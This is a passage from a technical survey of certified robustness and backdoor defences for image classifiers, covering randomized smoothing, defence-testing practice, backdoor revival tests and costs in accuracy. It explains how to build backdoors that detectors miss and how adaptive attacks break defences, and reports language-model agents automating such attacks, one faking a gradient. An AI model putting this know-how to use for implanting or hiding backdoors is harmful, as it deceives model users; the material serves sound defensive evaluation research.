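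Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations above the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution's values lie. The second step needs new copies because reusing those from the first would make a label that won the first vote partly by luck look more probable than it is.

If 9,100 of the 10,000 copies get the label "bird", p is about 0.90. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 0.64.

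To see why the guarantee holds, suppose an attacker moves the image by a distance d. The noisy copies then come from a cloud of the same shape with its centre moved by d. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and that even for this classifier the label's probability is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given point. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a move of 0.5 lowers the probability to 0.61 at worst, so "bird" still wins. At a distance of 0.64 it can reach 0.5, and the guarantee ends.

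The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, p is only 0.9993, which gives a radius of 1.60 with σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies the limit rises to 1.91, but the extra passes take time. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, measured 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image with 100,000 copies on a data-centre graphics card.

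Abstentions belong in the results as failures. *Robust Privacy* (2026) points out that leaving them out overstates the guarantee.

### Why more noise costs accuracy

The radius is proportional to σ, but more noise also hides more of the image and lowers p. For one image, the probability of the correct label might be 0.99 with σ = 0.25, 0.9 with σ = 0.5 and 0.6 with σ = 1. The radii would then be 0.58, 0.64 and 0.25, so the first doubling of the noise increases the radius slightly and the second cuts it by more than half. For a harder image, even the first doubling might make the vote wrong.

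Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet. The table gives certified accuracy for each noise level at the l2 radii where that level worked best.

| Noise σ | Accuracy of the vote on clean images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1, and 19% at radius 2 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3 |

In practice, the network also has to be trained on noisy images. When Lin and colleagues smoothed a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.5, the vote was right on 63.4% of clean images with this training and on 8.4% without it. Alternatively, a diffusion model can remove most of the noise from each copy before it is classified, so that the classifier does not need retraining.

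### A filter that invalidates the radius

The formula no longer applies if the system discards noisy copies on which the classifier is unsure and counts only the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives the example of a system that discards nine out of ten copies. If a label gets 90% of the remaining votes, the chance that a copy is both kept and given that label is only 9%. The proof limits how fast the 9% can change as the image is altered, but not how fast the 90% can, because altering the image also changes how many copies the filter keeps.

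In one of their constructed cases, the label changes at a distance of 0.1, but putting the filtered share of votes into the formula gives a radius of 0.19. They also found label changes inside the claimed radii of a published filter. The remedy is to leave the filter in place but count discarded copies in the total. With p_A as a lower bound on the winner's share of all copies and p_B as an upper bound on the runner-up's, the radius is

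(σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

In the constructed case, this gives exactly 0.1. The original formula still holds for some filters, including any that keeps a convex region of inputs.

### Laplace-bridged smoothing

Lin and colleagues try to avoid the thousands of passes with Laplace-bridged smoothing, which runs the network once on the original image and approximates the network near that image by a linear function. The method uses this approximation to estimate how noise would spread the logits, and converts the estimate into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities. It then draws 100,000 samples from that distribution, which takes much less compute than running the network, and puts the winning class's share of the samples into the usual bound and radius formula.

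With σ = 0.5, the reported certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 was 81.1%, compared with 41.4% for standard smoothing with noise training, and each image took 0.7 seconds. On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 58.2%, compared with 45.4%. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

However, these radii do not have the guarantee that Cohen and colleagues proved. That proof requires a lower bound on how often the real network gives the label under noise, while Lin and colleagues bound only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution. They prove that this distribution is close to the estimated spread of the logits when that spread is small, but the radius does not account for the difference, or for the error from treating the network as linear. The linear approximation assumes small noise, and noise with σ =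 0.5 typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by an l2 distance of about 28.

The paper's CIFAR-10 network was not trained on noisy images, and standard smoothing without such training was right on only 8.4% of images. The paper reports 85.4% accuracy for Laplace-bridged smoothing at a radius of zero, so this figure cannot describe the same noisy vote. The method's radii are best treated as estimates until someone proves a bound on the approximation error.

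### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, also reduce the number of passes, but they acknowledge that the guarantee is weaker. Their proxy certificate accepts an image's label if the network's confidence on one noisy copy of the image exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the defender runs full smoothing on 200 to 500 unlabelled images not used in training and chooses a value high enough that the proxy rarely accepts a label that full smoothing could not certify.

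The guarantee limits how often, on average over future images, the proxy approves a label that an attack has changed. With the default setting, the limit is 5% of all images, or 50 in 1,000. If the proxy approves 560 of those 1,000, roughly as it did in one test, up to 9% of the approved labels could be wrong. The errors may also be concentrated in a few classes, and the guarantee can fail if future images differ from those used to set the threshold.

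The table compares three methods on ImageNet, with all accuracies in per cent. Abstentions and rejections count as errors in the first column of results. Smoothing and the proxy use a ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5.

| Method | No attack | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.5 | Passes per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, two billion weights | 57.0 | 41.2 | Not reported | 1 | Each image, with certainty |
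| Randomised smoothing | 60.0 | 56.1 | 47.6 | 2,000 | Each image, with 99.9% confidence |
| Proxy certificate | 56.8 | 48.5 | 28.0 | 51 | Average over images |

The proxy uses 50 of its 51 passes to choose the label by a vote. Another version uses a single pass for both the label and the approval. A third version runs full smoothing only on images the proxy rejects, which recovers the lost coverage but still takes 829 passes on average at a radius of 0.14.

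The proxy becomes less useful as the radius grows, because the threshold has to allow for the attacker's influence on the noisy copy. At a radius of 0.5, the 5% allowance shrinks to about 0.4% on the calibration images. At 0.75, it falls below 0.1%, and 500 images are too few to verify a rate that low, so the basic version can't approve any images. Using many noisy copies of each calibration image makes larger radii possible. With an image transformer and 20,000 copies per calibration image, the proxy approved 38.9% of images at 0.75, compared with 59.8% for full smoothing.

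Smoothing has clearly better certified accuracy on ImageNet than LipNeXt when the defender can run thousands of passes. LipNeXt is the better choice when answers must be immediate or when even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high. The proxy suits tasks such as screening a large collection of images, where a known rate of mistakes is acceptable.

### Whether a certificate amounts to security

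Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure and may give its users false confidence. Their main point is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of label, whether or not the current label is right. For example, an attacker who makes a large change to a picture of a dog can get the classifier to label it "cat" with a certified radius of 0.64, and that certificate is valid even though the image is adversarial.

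A defender can answer part of this objection. If attackers can change an image by at most 0.5, the original is within the certified distance of 0.64 from the image received, so the classifier would have labelled the original "cat" too. The mistake is then an ordinary error, not the result of an attack. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label is stable against attackers who stay within the certified distance. The disagreement is therefore about whether real attackers stay within it, which the mathematics does not guarantee.

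An attacker can also use a different norm. An l2 radius of r covers l-infinity changes only up to r/√d, where d is the number of values in the image. LipNeXt's largest CIFAR-10 radius, 108/255, covers changes of about 2/255 to every value, a quarter of the usual 8/255 budget. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph by just 1/255 produces an l2 change of 1.5, which is outside a certified radius of 1. Rotations, shifts and most backdoor triggers are also outside these guarantees.

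Certificates can help attackers, because they can skip searching within a published radius. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This helps against attackers who can only query the model, but anyone with the weights can calculate the radii themselves.

In their view, the only reliable signal for a defender is a missing certificate, which could prompt a person to review the image. This would produce many false alarms. The best LipNeXt network labels 92.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but certifies only 55.8% at 108/255, so it would flag about 37% of the images despite labeling them correctly. At 36/255, that share would be 11%.

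An obvious objection to the paper is that partial protection is better than none. Cullen and colleagues answer that people who believe they have a guarantee may neglect other defences. This is plausible, but they support it by comparison with privacy guarantees, not by measuring how users of certificates behave. Their criticism is strongest against certificates presented without a budget. A defender can avoid much of it by stating the norm and radius and explaining why attackers are unlikely to exceed that radius.

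The code also has to implement the proof correctly, as the invalid filters show. A useful check is to attack the certified classifier within its radius, because one success on a certified image is strong evidence of an error. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) ran a similar check and found that accuracy under attack was higher than certified accuracy in every test. But it checked an l2 guarantee using l-infinity attacks computed on a substitute model, so passing was weak evidence that the certificates were right.

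## Testing whether a defence holds

Where no proof applies, the only evidence for a defence is that attacks on it have failed, so the evidence is only as good as the attacks. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial inputs that later analysis showed to be ineffective. A sensible test starts with cheap attacks, so that a weak defence fails early:

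1. Run the attacks that the defence was built to stop, including the simplest ones.
2. Run attacks it was not built for, such as other triggers, other norms and attacks that use no gradients.
3. Design an attack against this particular defence.
4. Repeat the tests on a larger dataset and on a different kind of network.
5. After a backdoor repair, try to bring the backdoor back.

Every test needs an undefended model for comparison, because an attack that also fails on that model can't be used to judge the defence. The test also needs to measure accuracy on clean inputs.

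### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

A defence can fail even the first test. When Abad and colleagues ran a data filter called incompatibility clustering on CIFAR-100, the *BadNets* attack still succeeded 93.8% of the time. Passing a test once is also weak evidence that a defence works. When they repeated one *BadNets* test ten times, attack success varied widely from run to run for more than half of the defences, although clean accuracy was mostly stable.

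For the second test, a few very different attacks are more informative than many similar ones. Abad and colleagues recommend using triggers that are hard to detect in different places. WaNet is hard to see in the picture but easy to detect in the activations, Adap-Blend is easy to see in the picture but hard to detect in the activations, and Grond is hard to detect in the picture, the activations or the weights. Most researchers test less broadly. The five attacks used most often in the 183 papers all date from 2021 or earlier.

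Defences against adversarial inputs also need to be tested with a variety of attacks. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of testing methods, describes a 2023 benchmark that tried nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths on 16 defended models. Under the worst attack for each model, accuracy was below random guessing, even where the average looked respectable. If a model scores 60% against one attack and 20% against another, its average is 40%, but an attacker who can choose between them will use the second and reduce its accuracy to 20%.

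### Hidden gradients

A defence has hidden gradients if the gradient that PGD follows is zero, random or misleading even though small changes to the input can still fool the classifier. The k-winners-take-all defence is an example.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. Values of 118 and 119 both become 112, so the gradient is zero and PGD leaves the image unchanged. But 121 becomes 128, so raising a pixel from 118 to 121 changes the network's input by 16, and an attacker who ignores the gradient can exploit that.

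Hidden gradients can also arise by accident. Talluri cites a 2025 study in which TRADES produced them at some combinations of batch size, learning rate and β. Several simple checks can reveal the problem:

| Check | Normal result | Sign of hidden gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one large step with many small ones | Many steps do more damage | One step does more damage |
| Compare PGD with an attack that only queries the model | PGD does more damage | The query attack does more damage |
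| Remove the perturbation budget | Accuracy falls to about zero | Some images survive any change |
| Try random changes within the budget | They rarely succeed where PGD failed | They often succeed where PGD failed |

The third check works because an attacker with no limit on how much it can change an image can replace the whole image with one from another class. Passing all the checks does not prove that PGD is reliable. A3 passed similar checks, but most of its gain under PGD disappeared under AutoAttack.

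### What AutoAttack's four parts contribute

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, runs four attacks with fixed settings, so a tester can't weaken it by tuning it badly. Each part covers a different way for an ordinary attack to fail:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that shrinks automatically when progress stalls. It guards against a badly chosen step size.
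- **APGD-DLR** runs the same search on a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary, instead of the largest loss within the budget.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It alters randomly placed squares of pixels and keeps the alterations that bring the image closer to a wrong label.

The need for the second part is easiest to see with numbers. For logits of 6.0, 3.5 and 1.0, multiplying all three by 100 leaves the label the same but raises the margin from 2.5 to 250. The softmax probability of the top class is then so close to 1 that the computer rounds the cross-entropy gradient to zero. APGD-DLR instead increases

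−(true class's logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

which is −2.5 / 5 = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. If the first breaks 300 of 1,000 images and the others break 50 more between them, the model has failed on 350. Talluri reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than the models' developers had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

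AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, and a defence can seem to help against all of them when it doesn't, as MeanSparse did. Talluri describes a later attack, Margin Decomposition, that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. AutoAttack therefore belongs in the second test and cannot replace the third.

### Attacks designed for the defence

The tester designs an adaptive attack by identifying what the defence relies on and attacking that. For the rounding defence, the tester can use BPDA, the workaround for zero gradients that exposed MeanSparse's weakness. If a detector screens the inputs, the attack also has to keep the detector's score low.

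Randomised defences need to be tested over repeated runs. Suppose a defence classifies an altered image correctly on 60% of runs. A single run will probably record it as robust, but an attacker who can submit the image five times has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of succeeding at least once. Relying on single runs contributed to inflated results for diffusion purification, which uses a generative model to clean each image before classifying it. Talluri reports that its apparent robustness collapsed when researchers in 2025 computed the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly. Taking a majority vote over several cleaned copies did not prevent this.

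An adaptive backdoor attacker designs the trigger or the training to evade the defence. Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of the defences they surveyed had been tested against an adaptive attacker. The share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). Some of those tests were probably weak, like the adaptive attack on MMDF, which did not account for the quantity that MMDF measures. A failed adaptive attack is stronger evidence for a defence if the tester also shows that the attack can beat a deliberately weakened version of that defence.

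### Letting language models run the attacks

Designing these attacks takes expert time, so researchers have tried to automate it. Carlini and colleagues collected 51 implementations of defences published in 46 papers, and 24 versions rewritten as exercises for students. They gave a language-model agent the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images to alter. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy on the altered images was less than half its accuracy on the unaltered ones.

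The agent worked in four steps. The numbers show how many of the 51 published defences Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, got through each one:

1. Run the defended classifier on an image: 31.
2. Make it produce usable gradients: 22.
3. Carry out a single-step attack: 13.
4. Extend it to a multi-step attack: 11.

Most failures came from messy code and from operations with no gradient. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library. When a defence had hidden gradients that pointed the wrong way, the agent never found a fix. In one case it made up a gradient that returned the sum of the pixel values.

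The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, July 2025) reported better results. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences, and a combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. These models are now well out of date, so current agents can probably break more. In *Claudini* (2026), which addresses a related problem, agents invented attacks on language models. The attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods, although they need access to the target's gradients.

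Defenders can use such agents as cheap extra attackers. In the early 2025 tests, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. The tester can easily verify a successful attack by running the classifier on the altered images, but an attempt may fail only because the agent couldn't get the code to run.

Automated screening can also help choose which models to test fully. Talluri describes a score, based on how well a network separates the classes internally, that takes about a thirtieth as long as PGD. Its rankings had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack's, so the two disagreed on the order of at most about one pair of models in ten. The study that introduced the score tested it only on convolutional networks.

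### From MNIST to ImageNet

Abad and colleagues found that about 73% of the defences they surveyed had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on ImageNet. To see whether results carry over, they ran representative defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using four networks, including an image transformer, and five attacks that poisoned up to 20% of the data. The 2,798 completed runs, which exclude those of two detectors, Neural Cleanse and Unicorn, took more than 170 days of computing time.

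The paper gives the number of defences as 16 in one place and 15 in others, probably because its list has 16 names but only 15 entries. I-BAU and a detector called BAN share an entry.

On MNIST, the choice of attack (BadNets, Blended or WaNet) made little difference. The two best defences were NAD and PDB, a training method in which the defender plants their own backdoor to override the attacker's. Both kept clean accuracy above 90% and reduced attack success to about 10–18%.

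CIFAR-100 was harder. Averaged over attacks and networks, PDB's clean accuracy was between 60.5% and 64.8%, depending on the poisoning rate, and attack success was between 20.7% and 36.7%. NAD's results were similar. The type of trigger also mattered much more. Both methods could reduce attack success to 1% or less for simple triggers, but the defences that stopped *Narcissus* most completely also reduced clean accuracy below 10%.

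Almost every defence failed on ImageNet. PDB did not finish within the ten-hour limit, and NAD, I-BAU and ABL severely reduced clean accuracy. Only Metasift, which picks out clean images from a poisoned training set, worked on all four networks. It kept clean accuracy between about 66% and 80% and reduced attack success to 1% or less.

Metasift's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only about 12%, so a tester who stopped there would have rejected it. The settings are a more likely cause than the difficulty of the dataset, because Metasift did better on ImageNet, which is harder. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings throughout, and they acknowledge that this probably understates what several of the methods can do. Their results are therefore better evidence that defences don't transfer without tuning than that they can't work on large datasets.

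Results also depended on the type of network. On CIFAR-100, a defence called Trap and Replace reduced average attack success to about 7% on a DenseNet, a convolutional network, but only to about 51% on the image transformer.

Consistent attack success rates across datasets can also be misleading. Trap and Replace and I-BAU had some of the most consistent rates in the study, but their clean accuracy on ImageNet was close to zero. A network that inaccurate rarely predicts the attacker's class, so a low attack success rate is not evidence that the defence works.

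### Whether a removed backdoor comes back

A repair can stop a trigger from working without removing what the network learned about it. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines removal as complete only if the repaired model gives the same outputs as a never-poisoned one on both clean and triggered images. A defender has no such model to compare with, so researchers test for remaining traces of the backdoor by trying to revive it.

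In a retuning test, the tester fine-tunes the repaired model for a few epochs on data that include a small number of poisoned images. If the backdoor returns much faster than a never-poisoned model would learn it, the repair left some of it in place. In a query test, the tester, who can only submit images and see the outputs, searches for a small addition to each triggered image that makes the trigger work again.

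Zhu and colleagues ran both tests on CIFAR-10 models after several repairs, including their own, BI-BAU. BI-BAU alters clean images so that they set off the backdoor but still show their original content, then trains the model to label them correctly. The "ideal" repair in the table fine-tunes the model on real triggered images, which a defender would not normally have. All figures are percentages averaged over ten attacks.

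| Repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success after repair | After retuning | After the query test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 97.0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| ANP | 86.3 | 17.1 | 51.4 | 45.0 |
| SAU | 84.4 | 10.8 | 77.7 | 45.7 |
| BI-BAU, target class unknown | 84.2 | 3.9 | 12.5 | 5.8 |
| Ideal | 87.4 | 0.4 | 10.0 | 1.5 |

Attack success measured immediately after a repair did not reliably show how much of the backdoor remained. SAU looked better than ANP at first but worse after retuning. Against *BadNets*, SAU reduced attack success to 3.0%, but retuning raised it to 96.9%. BI-BAU came close to the ideal repair on average, but it lowered clean accuracy by about 6 points. It was also less reliable on an image transformer, where retuning raised the success of *BadNets* from 3.3% to 55.0%.

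Retuning uses poisoned images, so it can also teach the model a backdoor from scratch. Zhu and colleagues report that never-poisoned models strongly resisted the same retuning, which suggests that most of the increase in attack success comes from remnants of the original backdoor. But when the trigger was a reflection of another picture, even the ideal repair, fine-tuning on the real trigger, had 70.8% attack success after retuning. Either the repair had failed to remove that backdoor or the backdoor was unusually easy to relearn. Retuning an otherwise identical, never-poisoned model on the same poisoned images would distinguish the two explanations.

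Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) ran a query test on their own repair, IMS, in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*. IMS learns which channels to prune, and checks its choice with an inverse mask that removes channels needed for clean images but should leave the backdoor working. With 100 clean images per class, median attack success after the repair was 4.2% across all their main tests. After the query test on traffic-sign models, attack success against IMS averaged about 60% over ten combinations of attack and network, compared with about 61% for FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning, and 40% for SAU.

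These figures are harder to interpret because the paper does not report the same test on a network that was never poisoned. The attacker could query the model without limit and tailor a change to each image, and an attack like that can fool an ordinary network too. Part of the 60% may therefore come from adversarial inputs rather than a surviving backdoor. The practical risk is the same if attackers can query the model that freely, but more thorough removal would help against a surviving backdoor, while adversarial inputs call for adversarial training or a limit on queries.

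### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A model that passes all of these tests may still have a backdoor. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable under certain standard cryptographic assumptions. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of the 2022 constructions.

One kind of backdoor adds a digital signature check to the classifier and responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the attacker's secret key. No efficient test that only queries the classifier can distinguish it from a clean one, but anyone who inspects the weights can find the check.

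The other is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a two-class network with one hidden layer of random, untrained weights. In the clean network, each neuron's weights come from a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction. The attacker instead draws them from a distribution with covariance

I + θννᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, θ is a positive number and ν is a secret direction of length 1 that involves only a few of the inputs. Adding λν to an input then shifts each neuron's sum by a random amount with standard deviation λ√(1 + θ), compared with λ in a clean network. With θ = 3, the typical shift is twice as large. Because ReLU keeps only the positive sums, the average activation rises and can push the input across the class boundary.

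To find the backdoor, a defender would have to detect the extra variance without knowing ν, a problem called sparse principal component analysis. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve this problem for suitable settings. That assumption is based on the conjectured difficulty of finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a large random graph. A defender with unlimited computing power might still detect the backdoor.

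Eggen and colleagues adapted the idea to trained ResNet-18 and image-transformer classifiers. They chose a direction in the network's late activations that separates two classes, such as ships and trucks, and kept only its largest entries. They then amplified the weights along that direction, merged the change into the output layer, and searched for a trigger that moves activations the same way. The triggers worked 85% to 100% of the time across 16 combinations of network, dataset and classes.

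Part of that success came from the triggers alone, which fooled the unmodified networks between 0% and 96% of the time. For cars labelled as trucks, modifying the network raised the success rate only from 91% to 95%. The modification also reduced the ResNet-18's clean accuracy by up to 9 percentage points, which a buyer might notice, although the transformers lost at most 3.

Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 cases. This was expected, because the method looks for a patch that works on images of every class, and these triggers only have to work on one. Pruning, adding noise to the weights and limiting their size also left most of the backdoors working. The experiments did not include activation clipping or a search for large margins.

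Eggen and colleagues conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for theirs. The conjecture is limited to suitable settings, which they can't yet specify, and to a defender who has no clean version of the model and cannot train one. The original proof doesn't carry over because trained weights are not independent random numbers and a defender can estimate the secret direction from the classes. Eggen and colleagues also describe another 2026 construction, by Choudhary and colleagues, that has a proof for pretrained image classifiers. However, that proof compares the backdoored model with a clean one that has random noise added to its weights, not with the original model.

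A defender can still protect a model against an undetectable backdoor. A certificate that the defender computes for the finished model guarantees that no input change within its radius will alter the prediction, even if that change is a trigger the defender knows nothing about. To protect against larger triggers, a defender who can't rule out such a backdoor needs to control the training or use a supplier they trust.

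## Measuring what a defence costs in accuracy

A defender who can't rule out a backdoor may repair the model as a precaution, which can lower accuracy even if the model was clean. Adversarial training lowers accuracy even if no one attacks. The measured loss depends heavily on the model used for comparison. For example, Hou and Liu's ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 to resist changes of 8/255, had 84.07% clean accuracy. That is 11.0 percentage points below their ordinary ResNet-18 (95.09%), 9.0 points below a public ResNet-18 (93.02%), and 15.4 points below the best published CIFAR-10 classifier (99.50%).

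### Choosing the reference model

The reference should be the model that the defender would otherwise use, or the one that isolates the effect in question.

| Question | Model with the defence | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| What does adversarial training itself cost? | The robust network | The same network trained on the same data without attacks |
| What does a defender give up by deploying a robust model? | The robust network | The most accurate ordinary classifier the defender could deploy |
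| What does a repair cost if the model has a backdoor? | The repaired model | The same model before the repair |
| What does a repair cost if the model has no backdoor? | A never-poisoned twin after the repair | The twin before the repair |
| How far is a repaired model from one that nobody poisoned? | The repaired model | The twin before any repair |

A defender can choose and check a reference in four steps:

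1. Decide which of these questions matters, and take the reference from that row.
2. If the aim is to isolate the defence, match everything else, including the network's design, its training images and the length of training.
3. Check that the reference is fully trained. If a little more ordinary training raises its accuracy, it is too weak a starting point.
4. Repeat the comparison with several random seeds, and report the average and the spread.

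### Adversarial training: 186 models and several references

*VanillaBench*, from July 2026, compares the 186 robust models listed on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The robust models date from 2018 to 2024, so the results do not cover newer methods. Some of the accuracies used for comparison come from Papers with Code, a public list of published results. These include the best and median accuracy on each dataset, and the best accuracy achieved by the year each robust model appeared.

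A defended model can also be compared with an ordinary network of the same design. For about half the models, no accuracy figure existed for such a network, so the benchmark used a related design instead. The table shows the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points, with the number of models in brackets. The "direct match" column leaves out the models that were compared with a related design.

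| Dataset and budget | Best model | Best by that year | Median model | Matched design | Direct match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 (98) | 12.0 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 7.6 (96) | 7.9 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 (20) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 (20) | 4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 (38) | 29.5 | 29.4 | 24.3 | 17.5 (38) | 14.0 (10) |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 (30) | 17.9 | 17.8 | 9.5 | 8.5 (30) | 8.5 (30) |

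On ImageNet, the accuracy gap between a defended classifier and the best model shrinks by about half when the comparison uses an undefended model of the same design. That half comes from the choice of network and training data, which a defender may be able to change. On CIFAR-10, comparing against models from the same year makes almost no difference, because ordinary classifiers had already reached 99.37% accuracy by 2019.

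The direct matches are the best evidence here of how much accuracy adversarial training itself loses, particularly on CIFAR-100. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy and is listed in the benchmark as 20.21 points below its substitute. That implies the substitute scored 95.34%, exactly the figure the benchmark uses for the same substitute on CIFAR-10. A similar network, WideResNet-28-10, scores only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 figure was probably used in the CIFAR-100 comparison by mistake, which would inflate the 17.5-point average.

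Directly matched networks can still differ in how they were trained. About a quarter of the robust models on the two CIFAR l-infinity lists used extra training data, which also tends to make ordinary networks more accurate. Comparing them with ordinary networks trained only on the standard data would therefore understate the accuracy lost to the defence. For ImageNet, the benchmark uses accuracies from older training recipes, although higher accuracies are available for some of the same networks.

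The averages also include many early or weak models. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust models on each list were closer to the best ordinary classifier, trailing it by an average of 5.9 points for l-infinity and 5.7 for l2. The ten most robust models still trailed by an average of 21.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet. The smallest loss on the CIFAR-10 l-infinity list was 4.3 points, for MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one.

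### Running a backdoor repair on a never-poisoned twin

Papers on backdoor repair usually report how much accuracy the backdoored model lost. This figure combines the effect of removing the backdoor with the damage the repair would do to any model. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, October 2026) separates the two by also running each repair on a twin model that was never poisoned. It calls the twin's accuracy loss the tare, after the weight of an empty container that a scale subtracts. The no-attack results for activation clipping measure the same kind of loss.

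Xu and colleagues used BackdoorBench's software to train backdoored models and twins with the same settings and random seeds. The software cannot run without any poison, so each twin's training set contained ten poisoned images out of 50,000. They accepted a twin only if the trigger worked less than 5% of the time. When they later bypassed the restriction and trained some twins with no poisoned images, the average tares changed by at most 0.35 points.

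Fine-tuning after a *BadNets* attack on CIFAR-10 shows how the calculation works:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 91.6% | 90.6% | 1.01 |
| Never-poisoned twin | 93.7% | 93.6% | 0.13 |

The reported cost then splits into two parts:

reported cost = tare + interaction

Here that is 1.01 = 0.13 + 0.88. The interaction is the additional loss that occurs because the model was poisoned. If a paper measures the loss from a different starting model, the formula needs a third term, which is that model's accuracy minus the backdoored model's. For example, the repaired model is about 3.1 points less accurate than the undefended twin, and the poisoning itself accounts for 2.06 of those points.

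The interaction left after subtracting the tare does not isolate the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor, because the backdoored model also starts with lower accuracy, which can change how it responds to a repair. Xu and colleagues tested this with clean models that they had deliberately made worse. When they mislabelled 3% of the training images at random, the model started 1.21 points below its twin and the interaction was −0.65. When they instead removed a quarter of the training data, the model started 1.12 points lower and the interaction was +0.25, which was not clearly different from zero. Neither model had a backdoor and both started about equally far below their twins, so the interaction depends on why the starting accuracy is low.

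The table gives the *BadNets* results for all eight defences, in percentage points. A negative reported cost means accuracy rose. Each row averages 11 runs, except the Neural Cleanse row, which averages the eight runs in which that defence removed the backdoor.

| Defence | Reported cost | Tare | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
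| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |
| ABL | 9.39 | 33.2 | −23.8 |

Fine-pruning appears not to reduce the accuracy of a backdoored model, but it lowers that of an otherwise identical clean model by about one percentage point. SAU and I-BAU also reduce accuracy more in the clean model than in the backdoored one. ABL ruins most clean models because all the examples it unlearns are clean.

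Neural Cleanse repairs a model only if it detects a backdoor, so a clean model loses accuracy only after a false alarm. The method wrongly flagged five of the 11 clean twins, and repairing those lowered their accuracy by 2.71 points on average, while the other six lost nothing. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues forced the repair on every twin, and accuracy fell by 3.40 points, compared with 0.78 on backdoored models. They explain that the search finds a small, real trigger in a backdoored model but produces a large, diffuse pattern in a clean one, and unlearning that pattern does more damage.

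The accuracy loss measured for ANP is probably lower than a real defender would see, because BackdoorBench decides how many neurons to prune by measuring attack success on triggered test images, which a defender does not have. When Xu and colleagues instead pruned as much as possible without exceeding a set loss of clean accuracy, ANP's measured accuracy loss rose to 6.44 points.

### The expected cost when a backdoor is only a possibility

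If a model has a backdoor with probability p, the expected accuracy cost of repairing it is

(1 − p) × tare + p × reported cost

Suppose a defender thinks that a downloaded model has a 5% chance of being backdoored. On the *BadNets* figures, the expected cost of fine-tuning is

0.95 × 0.13 + 0.05 × 1.01 ≈ 0.17 points

For I-BAU, it is

0.95 × 5.70 + 0.05 × 3.85 ≈ 5.6 points

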